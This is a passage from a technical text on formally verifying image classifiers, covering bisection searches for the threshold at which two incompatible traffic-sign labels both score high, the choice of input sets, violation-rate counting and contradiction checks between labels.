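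For the traffic-sign network with 500 neurons per layer, the highest counterexample is at 200 and the proof is at 475, so the critical threshold is one of the 275 whole numbers from 200 to 474. Halving the range with each query would find it in at most nine decided queries, since 275 is less than 2^9 (512). The first query would be at 338, where a counterexample would leave 338 to 474 and a proof would leave 200 to 337.

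For the digit network, the limits are 60 and 90 out of 100, which leaves the 30 numbers from 60 to 89 to search in at most five queries. The output-layer limit could shorten both searches without extra queries. If the two weight rows differ in half their positions, that limit is 375 out of 500 in one search and 75 out of 100 in the other. The first search would then have 176 candidates and need at most eight queries, and the second would have 16 candidates and need at most four.

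At 90 minutes per query, nine queries would take at most 13.5 hours, but only if the solver decides each one, and it has already failed at 300.

### What to report after a timeout

A timeout leaves both limits unchanged. If the solver times out at 300, the critical threshold may still be anywhere from 200 to 474, and the search has to continue on both sides. Finding the highest threshold below 300 at which the solver still finds a counterexample takes up to seven queries, and finding the lowest threshold above 300 at which it still finds a proof takes up to eight. A proof below 300 or a counterexample above it would also settle the query at 300. These query counts assume that the solver succeeds more often further from 300, which is likely but not certain.

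The result is an interval, and the report should give both ends. A hypothetical report might read, "Some input gives both labels at least 240 of 500 matches, and no input gives both at least 410. Thresholds from 241 to 409 remain undecided after 90 minutes each." Reporting the midpoint, 325, would wrongly suggest that the exact threshold is known. The report should also include the image that establishes the lower end, so that others can check it.

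Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report one range of confidences for which they proved robustness, one for which they refuted it, and sometimes an open range between them. After three hours, the open range was 1.9 wide on average for their tool, VHAGaR, and 154.7 for Marabou. In one test on handwritten digits, they looked for the highest confidence a network could have in a 2 that it would classify as a 3 once a black square was placed at the centre. VHAGaR left no open range, while Marabou left one 86.6 wide.

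### Saving work between queries

Bisection with an unmodified verifier repeats much of its work, because the queries concern the same network and overlapping sets of pictures. Strong and colleagues therefore built the maximization into the search. Their extension of Marabou splits the problem as the ordinary verifier does, but keeps searching for the maximum instead of stopping at the first input above a fixed threshold. It ran faster than bisection, and did better than MIPVerify, an existing optimizer, on some problems and worse on others. Their method maximizes a weighted sum of outputs, so for the two-label fault one would first add neurons that compute the lower of the two scores.

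Another approach still runs separate queries but reuses what the solver learned in earlier ones. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) applies this to finding the largest change to a picture that leaves the label intact. A conflict is a combination of choices, such as "this neuron on and that one off", that the solver has ruled out. Conflicts found under a higher limit on the change remain valid under a lower one, because the lower limit permits no new changes.

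The same reasoning should apply to thresholds, but only when they increase. A combination that cannot give both labels 250 matches cannot give them 300 either, but one that fails at 300 may succeed at 250. Bisection can therefore keep all its conflicts when it moves to a higher threshold after a counterexample, but when it moves to a lower one after a proof, it must drop those that depended on the higher threshold.

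Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, also search for a point at which an answer changes, but they vary the number of ReLUs fixed along one branch of the verifier's search. The verdict boundary is the point at which the verifier has fixed enough ReLUs for a proof. An ordinary verifier fixes one ReLU at a time and recalculates the bounds after each, whereas their tool, BMiner, fixes several at once and goes back by binary search if it overshoots. A second version estimates where the boundary lies from how fast the bounds improve.

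On 500 robustness problems for five networks, the second version cut the average time by 17 to 29 per cent compared with α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. The largest reduction was 44.7 per cent, and in the worst case the second version was 16.7 per cent slower. The simpler version cut the time by about 4 per cent on most networks. Neither version locates a critical threshold, but both could shorten each query in the search for one. The estimate in the second version also suggests an improvement to bisection. When a verifier that calculates bounds fails to find a proof at 0.6, its bounds often show how far it fell short, and that amount is a better guide to the next threshold than the midpoint.

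### Why queries near the critical threshold tend to be slow

Just below τ*, counterexamples exist but are rare. Suppose the lower of the two scores falls linearly as a picture moves away from the best one, and only 20 pixel values matter. The pictures that reach τ then form a 20-dimensional cube around the best picture, with sides proportional to τ* − τ. Halving τ* − τ halves every side and divides the volume by 2^20, about a million.

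Hidden vectors that match both labels similarly become rarer as the required number of matches rises. With 500 positions and two weight rows that differ in 250 of them, just over a quarter of all hidden vectors give both labels at least 250 matches, but fewer than one in ten billion give both at least 300. The solver must also find an image that produces one of these rare vectors.

Just above τ*, no counterexample exists, but the verifier needs nearly exact bounds to prove it. If the true maximum is 0.58, a proof at 0.9 still works when the bound is 0.3 too high, but a proof at 0.6 works only when the error is less than 0.02. To get bounds this tight, the verifier has to split the problem into many more cases. The small one-input network, whose critical threshold is 0, also needed more or better-placed splits at lower thresholds.

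Cheng and colleagues explain their undecided query at 300 of 500 this way, but that is a conjecture, since they didn't locate the border. Their digit network gives it some support. With factoring, the solver took about a minute at 30 and at 90 of 100, but nearly eleven minutes at 60. However, 30 is below the neutral mark, and 90 is so high that the last layer probably rules it out. Every query between these two ranges may be slow, however far it is from the border. Queries at 250, 350 and 400 on the traffic-sign network would help distinguish the two explanations.

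The conjecture resembles a classic finding about random 3SAT formulas. Almost all large formulas are satisfiable when they have fewer than about 4.3 clauses per variable, and almost none are above that ratio. Experiments since the early 1990s have found that the formulas hardest for solvers cluster around this ratio.

A verification query only loosely resembles a random satisfiability formula. The clauses that encode a network form a circuit with much repeated structure, whereas those of a random formula are independent. Raising the threshold changes only the final comparison, so the ratio of clauses to variables stays almost the same. The classic result on random formulas also describes averages over many formulas, so it can't be used to predict the behavior of one particular network. The answer can even change near a threshold where the proof is trivial. For example, a softmax classifier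 may have a critical threshold just below 0.5, yet the query at 0.51 is settled immediately because the scores sum to 1 and two labels can't both reach 0.51.

### Measurements on neural networks

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. They varied a softmax threshold, τ, and recorded the time to an answer, with a limit of two hours. Their property requires the network to give two similar inputs the same label if its confidence exceeds τ on both. The property becomes easier to satisfy as τ rises, so it too has a threshold at which the answer changes.

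| Threshold τ | Activity recognition (inputs differ by up to 0.01) | Particle classification (up to 0.001) | Aircraft collision avoidance (up to 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | counterexample, 11 s | timeout | proof, 6,914 s |
| 0.7 | timeout | timeout | proof, 6,355 s |
| 0.8 | timeout | proof, 58 s | not listed |
| 0.9 | proof, 11 s | proof, 38 s | not listed |
| 0.99 | proof, 7 s | proof, 5 s | proof, 146 s |

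For the activity-recognition network, which has 561 sensor inputs and 500 ReLUs, the answer changes somewhere between thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9. The two queries between those values timed out and the others took seconds, which is the expected pattern. For the other two networks, the tool found no counterexample at any threshold, and its proofs became faster as τ rose. This fits the idea that slack makes proofs easier, but Athavale and colleagues attribute the speedup to a higher threshold leaving less of the input space to check. If that were the only cause, 0.6 would be the slowest query for activity recognition, but it took only seconds. However, this evidence comes from one network at five thresholds. The collision-avoidance results are weaker evidence because the tool never confirmed that any input reaches such high confidence.

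Designers of verification benchmarks also look for hard queries between the easy ones. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a set of robustness problems, OVAL21, in which each photograph has its own limit on how far pixels may change, because a single limit for all photographs makes some queries trivial and others hopeless. The designers find a lower and an upper value for each limit by binary search with quick approximate methods, then set the limit two thirds of the way from the lower value to the upper.

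In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers closer to the threshold. For small networks, they calculated the exact size of the smallest input change that can switch the label, then set the permitted change slightly below it, so they knew the label could not switch. Five leading verifiers each solved between 19 and 27 of 31 such problems, within ten minutes per problem. When the permitted change was 99.9 per cent of the exact value, several verifiers reported counterexamples that don't exist, mostly because of numerical tolerances.

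A wrong answer is especially harmful in a bisection because it sends every later query to the wrong side. A false "unsatisfiable" is more dangerous than a false "satisfiable" because it comes with no counterexample to check. Troxell and colleagues also found some false "unsatisfiable" answers, on problems just beyond the exact value, and traced them to a bug in a popular verifier that its developers have since fixed. It makes sense to stop bisecting once the gap is close to the verifier's numerical tolerance, and to confirm the final proof with a second tool.

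A timeout can have causes other than a nearby border. Troxell and colleagues measured five sources of difficulty, including closeness to a violation, loose bounds, many undecided neurons and sensitivity spread over many inputs. In one existing set of digit problems, 16 stood out for extremely loose bounds. The size of the input set also matters. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) reports slower verification as the permitted change to each picture grows. The 2017 queries allowed every possible image, so the timeout at 300 has more than one plausible cause.

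### Choosing τ before the search

How high two scores must be to count as a fault depends on how the scores are used. The critical threshold doesn't determine this, because it describes only the network, but there are several ways to decide it.

The best source for the threshold is the system that acts on the scores. Suppose a car halts if "stop" (score_14) reaches 0.7 and drives on if "priority road" (score_12) reaches 0.8. The fault is then a picture that triggers both actions, with score_12 ≥ 0.8 and score_14 ≥ 0.7. One can bracket the maximum of min(score_12 − 0.8, score_14 − 0.7) in the same way as τ*, and the fault is possible exactly when this maximum is zero or more. If the car acts on the highest score whatever its value, the system supplies no threshold.

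Scores on correctly classified photographs, already suggested for logits, are the next best source for a threshold, and probably the most natural one for match counts. Suppose the threshold chosen this way is 340 of 500 matches. The published results for the 500-neuron network would not settle this query, because they leave every threshold from 201 to 474 open, and a threshold outside that range would be hard to justify.

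Calibration offers a third way to choose the threshold when scores are meant as probabilities. A sigmoid score is calibrated if the label is right for 90 per cent of the pictures on which it scores 0.9, and likewise at other values. The probabilities of two incompatible labels cannot sum to more than 1, so if both score above 0.5, at least one score is wrong for that picture. Any threshold above 0.5 is therefore defensible, and one just above 0.5 is the strictest test. But calibration is an average over many pictures, so a well-calibrated classifier can still give both labels 0.7 on a rare one.

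The threshold has to be chosen before the search, whatever its source. Anyone who knows τ*, or just an upper limit on it, can pick a higher threshold and report a proof. If 0.93 is the highest sigmoid value that both labels can reach on the same picture, the classifier still "never scores both labels at 0.94 or above". With softmax, a threshold of 0.51 always passes. With match counts, a passing threshold exists unless the two labels have identical weights. The digit network of 2017 fails at 60 of 100 and passes at 90, so a report that mentioned only the second query would present a proven guarantee and omit the failure. Similarly, a low enough threshold makes almost any network fail.

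There can be good reasons to use a confidence threshold that excludes some faults. Afzal and colleagues describe a network that recognized a horse with 86 per cent confidence but, after a small change to the picture, labelled it a deer with 24 per cent confidence. The network fails an ordinary robustness check. It passes if wrong labels count only when their confidence is at least 80 per cent, because every wrong label within the permitted change falls below that level. This threshold is reasonable if the system ignores answers below 80 per cent, but not if someone chose it after seeing the 24 per cent result so that the network would pass.

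An engineer can guard against this by writing down the threshold and the reason for it before the first query, and by listing every threshold tried. Publishing the interval for τ* is a stronger safeguard, because readers can then apply their own threshold.

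## Which images the answer covers

The critical threshold depends on the input set as well as on the network. If someone adds pictures to the set, the highest score that both labels reach on one picture may rise, but it can't fall. A proof for one set therefore also holds for any smaller set inside it, and a counterexample from one set also belongs to any larger set around it. Neither inference works the other way round. Suppose that a classifier with sigmoid scores gives these results for "priority road" and "stop" (the numbers are invented):

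| Input set | Critical threshold | Answer at τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of pixel values | 0.97 | satisfiable |
| Realistic sign pictures, as a second network describes them | 0.72 | satisfiable |
| Pictures very close to 500 chosen photographs | 0.41 | unsatisfiable |

An engineer could truthfully report a counterexample for this classifier over one set of images and a proof over another, so neither result means much unless the engineer also states which images it covers.

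### Every combination of pixel values

The largest input set lets each pixel take any value the image format permits. It can be defined without photographs, and Cheng and colleagues used it for all their queries in 2017. A proof over this set is the strongest available because it covers every image in that format, including signs in snow or at night, pictures from a broken camera and pictures designed by an attacker.

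Counterexamples from this set are often hard to use because nearly all of its pictures are noise. Choosing 2,700 values at random gives something like television static, and the query doesn't steer the search towards pictures of signs.

Classifiers can give such pictures high scores. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary search that randomly changes the best picture so far for each label and keeps the new version if it scores higher. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the median confidence reached 99.99 per cent within 200 generations, although the pictures looked nothing like digits. A network trained on 1,000 labels from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, was harder to fool. Its median confidence reached 21.59 per cent for pictures evolved pixel by pixel and 88.11 per cent for regular patterns.

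In the same year, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that small digit classifiers don't even require a search. They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network and counted an error whenever any digit scored above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35 per cent with softmax and 68 per cent with separate sigmoid outputs. Their explanation is that these networks behave almost linearly, so scores become more extreme as inputs move away from the training data. (About half the values in this noise were negative, whereas the digit pictures use values from 0 to 1. A verifier restricted to valid pixel values could not have returned these samples.)

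Newer networks have the same weakness. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started with a black picture and repeatedly set one colour channel of a random pixel to a random value, keeping each change only if it raised the target label's confidence. They allowed 50,000 attempts per label, then retrained each network with fooling pictures as an extra class and allowed 150,000.

| ImageNet classifier | Median confidence | Share of pixels changed | Median confidence after retraining |
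|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 96.85% | 2.35% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 1.25% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 99.61% | 3.62% | 99.99% |

Retraining did help against one older attack, which evolves pictures pixel by pixel. ResNet-50's median confidence on these pictures fell from 79.51 to 2.60 per cent.

All these searches raised one label at a time, so they don't show that two incompatible labels can score high together. The search by Nguyen and colleagues did worst on dogs and cats. One of their explanations is that ImageNet has many similar breeds, and softmax gives one breed a high score only if the related breeds score low. If so, separate sigmoid outputs would remove that constraint, and some of the same pictures might score high on several breeds at once.

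The set of all pixel values also includes pictures that show both signs, such as a collage with a stop sign on the left and a priority road sign on the right. Each label is true of one object, so two high sigmoid scores are arguably correct. The query contains only conditions on pixels and scores, so it still counts those two high scores as a fault. A proof over all pixel values would mean that, in every such collage, the classifier fails to give a high score to at least one of the signs.

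A noise counterexample still matters if the classifier could receive a picture like it. An attacker may be able to send image data straight to the classifier, and the search by Gupta and colleagues requires only the classifier's scores, not its weights. A damaged sensor or cable can produce unexpected frames. A program that looks for signs in a street scene will sometimes send the classifier a patch of leaves or wall. If a filter rejects odd pictures first, the engineer can add the filter's conditions to the query and see whether any counterexample remains. A noise counterexample also refutes an unrestricted claim that the classifier "never" scores both labels high. But if the camera works and nobody can tamper with its output, a picture of static is weak evidence of how the car will behave on the road.

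### Pictures close to real photographs

Local robustness queries use a much smaller input set, which consists of one photograph and every image whose pixel values are all within, say, 5 levels of the photograph's. A counterexample then looks like the photograph, so the error is easy to see. For example, it may be an ordinary picture of a stop sign that scores 0.7 on both labels.

The proof for one image covers a tiny fraction of possible pictures. Each pixel value can change by at most 5 levels in either direction, which gives it at most 11 options. That makes about 10^2812 pictures, out of about 10^6502 possible ones. Repeating the proof for all 51,840 images in the German dataset would hardly change the ratio. Most of the pictures left out are noise, but they also include almost every photograph that a car will take in future. For example, if the sun comes out, most pixel values in a photograph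 of the same stop sign from the same position can change by more than 5 levels.

The choice of starting photographs therefore largely determines how informative the result is. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a stop sign is a poor choice, because its score for "priority road" is probably too low for a tiny change to lift it to the threshold. A better method is to run all available photographs through the classifier and rank them by the lower of the two scores, from highest to lowest. The photographs near the top of this list are the most likely to have counterexamples, so proving that they have none is least trivial.

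Photographs that hide the differences between the two signs are also worth including. Colour is hard to judge in a faded or backlit sign, and the outline can disappear if the sign is small, blurred, covered in snow or partly behind a branch. Other signs can be useful too, since a yield sign that scores 0.5 on both labels is already close to the fault. Photographs that show both signs should be left out, for the same reason as the collage. Difficult cases don't show how common the fault is, so the engineer should also test a random sample of photographs and report its results separately.

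### Realistic pictures from a second network

Ideally, the input set would contain every realistic picture of a sign and nothing else, but nobody can define this set with inequalities on pixel values. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a car that must slow down whenever a stop sign appears. If engineers could define a stop sign in terms of pixels, they wouldn't need machine learning to detect one. Xie et al. instead train a second network, which they call a specification network, and use its output in the property, which becomes "if the second network detects a stop sign, the first must make the car slow down". They call the approach neuro-symbolic because it combines neural networks with logical conditions.

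To restrict a search to realistic pictures, Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder. This is a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and then tries to restore it, which works best for pictures like those in its training data. The two-label query would then look for a picture x with

|x_i − g(x)_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, score_12(x) ≥ τ and score_14(x) ≥ τ,

where g(x) is the restored picture. A smaller ε gives a stricter definition of "realistic". The verifier has to analyse both networks together, and Xie and colleagues modified Marabou to do so.

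The tests covered handwritten digits and the first ten labels of the German traffic signs, which include neither priority road nor stop. One test checked whether the classifier was confident about every picture that the autoencoder restored well, and every run found a counterexample. Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples for digits were often random noise, and none of those found looked close to the dataset. With the autoencoder, the examples shown are recognizable. The networks were very small. For traffic signs, both the classifier and the autoencoder had one hidden layer of ten neurons and received pictures of 16 by 16 pixels.

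In a different test, they trained a detector for each sign and proved that the classifier agreed whenever the detector reported its sign. This proof, too, would cover no images if the detector never reported its sign.

An autoencoder gives no probability for a picture, so ε has no obvious meaning. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, therefore use a flow model, which turns a list of random numbers z into a picture with the same number of values and also works in reverse. One of its main building blocks splits the numbers into two groups, a and b, and computes

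a′ = a

b′ = b + m(a),

where m is a small ReLU network. Subtracting m(a′) from b′ undoes the step. Training adjusts these layers until random values of z produce pictures like those in the dataset.

The complete model stretches space by the same factor everywhere, so the pictures it rates as most typical come from the most probable values of z. If z has a suitable distribution and the picture has 100 pixels, these values are the ones that satisfy

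|z_1| + |z_2| + … + |z_100| ≤ r.

A larger r allows less typical pictures. Verifiers can handle this condition because it consists of linear pieces. The engineer attaches the classifier to the flow model and has the verifier search over z instead of pixels. For the road signs, the engineer could train one flow model on stop signs and another on priority road signs, then look for a typical picture of either sign that scores high on both labels.

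Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a flow model for each digit on 10-by-10-pixel images and compared the counterexamples for a simple classifier with about 90 per cent accuracy. Like Xie and colleagues, they define confidence as a label's logit minus one tenth of the sum of the other nine, which gives an unbounded number rather than a percentage. This confidence resembles the centred score, but adding 10 to every logit raises the confidence by 1.

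| Fault | Search over all pixel values | Search with the flow model |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier answers 7 or 8 with a confidence of at most 17 | Noise | Pictures that resemble a 7 or an 8, from the most typical 1 per cent |
| The classifier answers 0 or 9 with a confidence above 8 on an untypical picture | Noise | Unusual pictures of a 0 or a 9, from the tail of the distribution |

The second row is closer to the road-sign fault because it also involves scores that are too high. The comparison is encouraging but small, since it was made by looking at pictures for four digits.

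In another experiment, they kept the set of typical pictures fixed and raised the confidence threshold in several steps from 1 to 15. A picture was a counterexample if its confidence was no higher than the threshold, so each increase made counterexamples easier to find, unlike in the road-sign property. They report that the choice of threshold can also make the counterexamples less typical. For two incompatible labels, this is probably most likely at high thresholds, where few pictures produce the fault and those that do may lie at the edge of the set.

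Abu Zaid and colleagues found that solvers tend to return extreme values of z, which often don't produce realistic pictures, even within the supposedly most typical 1 per cent. Suppose that z has 100 independent values from a Laplace distribution with scale 1, which has a sharp peak at zero. The most typical 1 per cent then contains every z whose absolute values sum to at most about 78. A z with one value of 78 and 99 zeros is on the edge of this set, although the chance that a given value is this far from zero is about 1 in 10^34. Abu Zaid and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing a distribution for z in which the sum of absolute values is usually around 3, which leaves less room for a single extreme value.

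A proof over such a set depends on how well the second network describes real signs. If the network leaves out some real signs, the proof doesn't cover them, and no counterexample reveals the omission. This error is more dangerous than admitting pictures that are not signs, which may make the verifier return noise again. Deliberately restricting the set to the most typical 1 per cent of pictures helps to find readable counterexamples, but a proof over that set would leave out the other 99 per cent.

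These percentages come from the flow model, and real pictures may not match them. When Abu Zaid and colleagues compared the actual sums |z_1| + |z_2| + … with the theoretical ones, they matched poorly at the low end, where the most typical pictures lie. An engineer can measure the coverage directly by running new photographs backwards through the flow model and counting how many satisfy the condition. If 96 of 100 do, the proof covers about 96 per cent of photographs like these, but the covered photographs may include very few taken in fog.

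### Blur and brightness

When a change to a picture follows a known physical process with only a few adjustable numbers, the input set can consist of all permitted values of those numbers. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), from a project of the Hebrew University and the company Elbit Systems, applies this approach to an aircraft system that detects wildfires. The network receives two infrared pictures of the same place, each 25 by 25 pixels, an earlier one without fire and a current one that may show fire. The system raises an alarm if the network's single output score reaches a threshold τ, which the engineers set according to how many false alarms they could accept.

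Seen from far away, a new fire is smaller than a pixel, so its appearance depends mostly on the sensor's blur. Four numbers describe that appearance: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the pixel, its intensity, and the width of the blur, which varies between sensors. The property requires the score to stay at or above τ for every combination of these numbers within fixed ranges. This is also an output-threshold property, but here the fault is a score that is too low.

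The manufacturer's blur formula was too complicated for the verifier, α,β-CROWN, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it. This network turns the four numbers into a 5-by-5-pixel patch. A fixed layer adds the patch to a recorded background without fire, and the detector scores the result. The verifier could run for up to four hours on each background.

| Outcome | Backgrounds | Average time |
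|---|---|---|
| Proof that the score stays at or above τ | 548 | 2 h 14 min |
| Counterexample | 212 | 44 s |
| Timeout | 1,251 | limit of 4 h |

(These add up to 2,011, although the description of the set-up gives 1,698 backgrounds.)

The researchers had chosen the lowest intensity in the range because the detector handled it satisfactorily in random tests. The verifier still found a combination that the detector would miss on at least 212 backgrounds, so a search can find faults that random tests miss. But 62 per cent of the queries stayed undecided even with only four input numbers, so having few parameters doesn't guarantee a quick answer. The blur network and the detector together contain many neurons that the verifier may need to split.

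Each proof covers one background and applies to the imitation of the blur, not to the manufacturer's formula. On the validation data, the two differed by less than the sensor's noise, but Refaeli and colleagues have not yet verified that this holds for the whole range. Anyone with the formula can check a counterexample directly.

A second property needed no imitation. It required that making a fire up to twice as bright never reduce the score below its original value. Brightness enters as a single number s in

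picture = background + s · fire,

which is linear, so one extra layer represents it exactly. The verifier answered all 2,011 queries within five minutes each, with 1,134 proofs and 877 counterexamples. A counterexample here doesn't necessarily mean a missed fire, as the lower score may still be above τ.

The same kind of layer would work for road signs. Multiplying a photograph by s changes its brightness, and (1 − s) · photograph + s · grey gives a simple form of haze. For each photograph, the verifier could determine whether any brightness or any amount of haze makes both labels score high. A proof that none does would cover large changes that a limit of 5 levels per pixel excludes, but only changes in brightness or this form of haze.

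### The share of inputs with the fault

A "satisfiable" answer leaves open how many inputs produce the fault. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, propose counting them. They define the violation rate as

violation rate = number of inputs with the fault / number of inputs in the set.

An ordinary verifier can calculate this rate by checking whether a region of inputs contains any input with the fault and any input without it. If none has the fault, the region adds nothing to the count. If all have it, the whole region counts. Otherwise the method cuts the region in half and repeats both checks on each half. In an example with two inputs and 10,201 possible combinations, 8,951 have the fault, a rate of about 88 per cent.

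Exact counting soon becomes too slow. It took three to four hours for small networks with two inputs and didn't finish within 24 hours for networks with five. Marzari and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest in the class of counting problems called #P and at least as hard as finding a single counterexample.

The faster method, CountingProVe, estimates the rate. It samples some inputs with the fault, cuts the region so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining region is small enough to count exactly, then scales the count back up. Every input with the fault has a one-in-two chance of being kept at each cut, so the estimate is right on average even if the cuts are uneven. To get a lower limit, the method reduces each estimate slightly and takes the smallest of 350 runs. Counting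 the inputs without the fault in the same way gives an upper limit. Each limit is correct with at least 99 per cent probability.

Marzari and colleagues applied this to the aircraft collision-avoidance rule that "clear of conflict" must never have the worst score. Between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent of inputs broke the rule for one network, and between 0.45 and 5.01 per cent for another. Each estimate took about four hours. They suggest using such rates to choose the safest of several networks, but the ranges for the five networks they list all overlap, so these estimates are too coarse to rank them.

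For binarized networks, a program can count the solutions of the logical formula instead of stopping at the first. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) describes a translation that preserves the number of solutions and a method that estimates that number to within a chosen error, with a chosen probability of being right. The gate-by-gate translation of the 2017 networks also preserves the number, because the input bits determine every other variable, so each faulty picture corresponds to exactly one solution.

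The fraction of all possible inputs that produce two high scores would mostly describe noise. The 2017 traffic-sign networks have 2^2352 possible inputs, or about 10^708. If one in a trillion produced two high scores, there would still be about 10^696 such pictures, and possibly none would look like a sign. This fraction equals the probability of a fault only if every input is equally likely, which is never true of images from a camera. With a flow model, one can instead draw z from its own distribution, so that typical pictures count for more.

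Random sampling takes the least computation of any way to estimate a rate. If none of 10,000 random inputs has the fault, the rate is below about 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but sampling can't show that it is zero. In the wildfire results, sampling or counting could show whether the detector misses the fire at one extreme combination of position, blur and intensity or across half the permitted range, for each of the 212 backgrounds with a counterexample.

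## What a contradiction shows and what its absence leaves open

You usually need to know the right answer to tell that a classifier is wrong, but you don't when it contradicts itself. If a picture of a single sign scores 0.8 on "priority road" and 0.7 on "stop", at least one of the two scores is wrong, whichever sign it is. Cheng and colleagues offered little more argument than this in 2017, when they wrote that such a property "clearly demonstrates a risk behavior".

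### Reasons for the check

Because the query doesn't require a correct label, it also works on unlabelled pictures. An engineer can run a classifier over a million frames from test drives and count those on which both scores are high, whereas measuring accuracy on the same frames would require people to label them. Treating two high scores as an error assumes that the picture shows one object and that a high score means the classifier has predicted the label to be true. The second assumption is reasonable for a sigmoid value of 0.8 but not for a match count below half the positions.

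The query also doesn't require a description of a stop sign in pixels, which Xie and colleagues consider infeasible. A proof over all pixel values needs no such description, but finding a counterexample that is a readable picture instead of noise may still require a flow model or something similar.

The fault takes up two lines of the property file, so a safety engineer with no training in machine learning can review it. The label numbers are easier to get wrong, because a query about labels 12 and 13 looks as plausible as one about 12 and 14, even though 13 is "yield". The engineer also has to be sure that the labels exclude each other. Traffic lights in Germany and Britain show red and amber together just before green, so a rule against that pair would report a fault where there is none.

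Labelled data can expose such mistakes. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote rules for driving videos and kept only those that every annotation in the dataset satisfied. This filter can also remove good rules. They had to drop the rule "it is not possible to both move towards and move away" because some annotations were wrong.

A failed check also produces a picture that engineers can look at, run through the deployed program and pass on to whoever trains the network. The picture is more specific evidence than a fall in accuracy, but it doesn't explain why both scores are high. Training on it may not help, as Gupta and colleagues found with their fooling pictures.

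### Contradictions in practice

The best-known evidence that trained networks score incompatible labels high often enough for the check to be useful comes from ROAD-R, although its headline figure is easy to misread. The dataset consists of 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. Boxes mark the road users and traffic lights, and each box has some of 41 labels for what the object is, what it is doing and where it is. Giunchiglia and colleagues added 243 logical requirements. Of these, 214 exclude pairs of labels, such as "red traffic light" and "green traffic light". Another 27 are conditions like "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". The last two require every box to have an agent label (traffic lights count as agents) and every agent except a traffic light to have a location label.

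They trained six video models on this data and measured how often the labels on a predicted box broke at least one of the 243 requirements. A label counted as present if it scored above a threshold θ, and as absent otherwise. The lowest violation rate, at θ = 0.1, was above 90 per cent, and the rate reached 99 per cent at θ = 0.9.

These figures are not rates of contradiction. Raising a threshold can only remove contradictory pairs, yet the violation rate was higher at 0.9 than at 0.1. The likely reason is that a higher threshold leaves more boxes with no labels at all. Such a box has no agent and no location, so it breaks exactly two requirements. Most of the predicted boxes broke roughly two, which suggests that missing labels account for much of the total, especially at high thresholds. (At θ = 1 every box is empty and the rate is 100 per cent, without a single contradictory pair.)

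In ROAD-R, each of the six models labelled some traffic light both red and green at θ = 0.5, and the paper shows a picture for every model. But its violation rates count both incompatible labels and missing ones, so they don't show how common these contradictions are. Better detection did not guarantee fewer violations, since the RCGRU model detected road events more accurately than C2D but broke more requirements per box.

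*Coupled Scene Graph Anticipation* (Zeno, Sisodia and colleagues, 2026) reports the measurement closest to the two-label fault. Its models take the start of a home video and predict how a person will relate to an object a few frames later. Each spatial or contact relation has its own sigmoid value, so "sitting on" and "standing on" can both score high. The researchers listed seven pairs of mutually exclusive relations and counted how often the two highest-scoring relations in a group formed such a pair. They also measured recall, the share of annotated relations that appear among the 20 highest-scoring predictions.

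| Model | Top two relations exclude each other | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 54.40% | 44.15% |
| With links between relations that share a person or object | 45.92% | 42.21% |
| The same, with a training penalty on excluded pairs | 4.07% | 35.18% |

The count uses the labels' ranks and sets no minimum score. If "sitting on" scores 0.95, "standing on" 0.03 and everything else lower, that counts as a contradiction even though only one score is high. The 54 per cent is therefore an upper estimate of how often the pair leads its group with two high scores. The experiment was also small, with 600 training videos and four passes through them on one consumer graphics card. Longer training might lower the rate.

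Zeno and colleagues also prove that the usual evaluation cannot detect these contradictions. It keeps only the highest-scoring relation in each group, so the second-highest score has no effect on recall. Test accuracy for traffic signs has the same limitation. If "stop" scores 0.90 on a picture of a stop sign, the prediction counts as correct whether "priority road" scores 0.01 or 0.89.

### Errors that pass and alarms that are false

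A network that calls every stop sign "priority road" can pass the two-label check if it scores "priority road" at 0.97 and "stop" at 0.02 on each of them. In any network, exchanging the last-layer weights and constant terms of labels 12 and 14 swaps the two labels' scores. The lower of the two scores stays the same on every picture, and so does the critical threshold. The check therefore gives the same result for a network that is right about both signs and for one that is wrong about both.

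Ordinary testing quickly exposes an error this large, because the swapped network fails on nearly every stop sign in the test set. Rare errors in which only the wrong label scores high are harder to find, such as a faded stop sign that scores 0.97 on "priority road" and low on "stop". The two-label check misses these errors because it only flags images on which both labels score high. Finding them requires either a correct label for the image, as in local robustness, or a second network that recognizes stop signs, as Xie and colleagues propose.

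A counterexample can also be a false alarm. At a junction, a badly placed crop can include the main road's priority road sign and the side road's stop sign, and two high scores may then be correct, as with the collage. Such pictures are hard to exclude from the input set with conditions on pixels, so a person has to look at each counterexample before calling it a fault. Including them doesn't undermine a proof, which still covers the pictures that matter.

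A counterexample may also be harmless because a third label outscores both signs. Suppose that "yield" scores 0.95, "priority road" 0.7 and "stop" 0.65. A car that acts only on the highest score gives way, and the contradiction between the other two has no effect. The query can exclude these cases with an added condition:

score_12 ≥ score_j and score_14 ≥ score_j, for every other label j.

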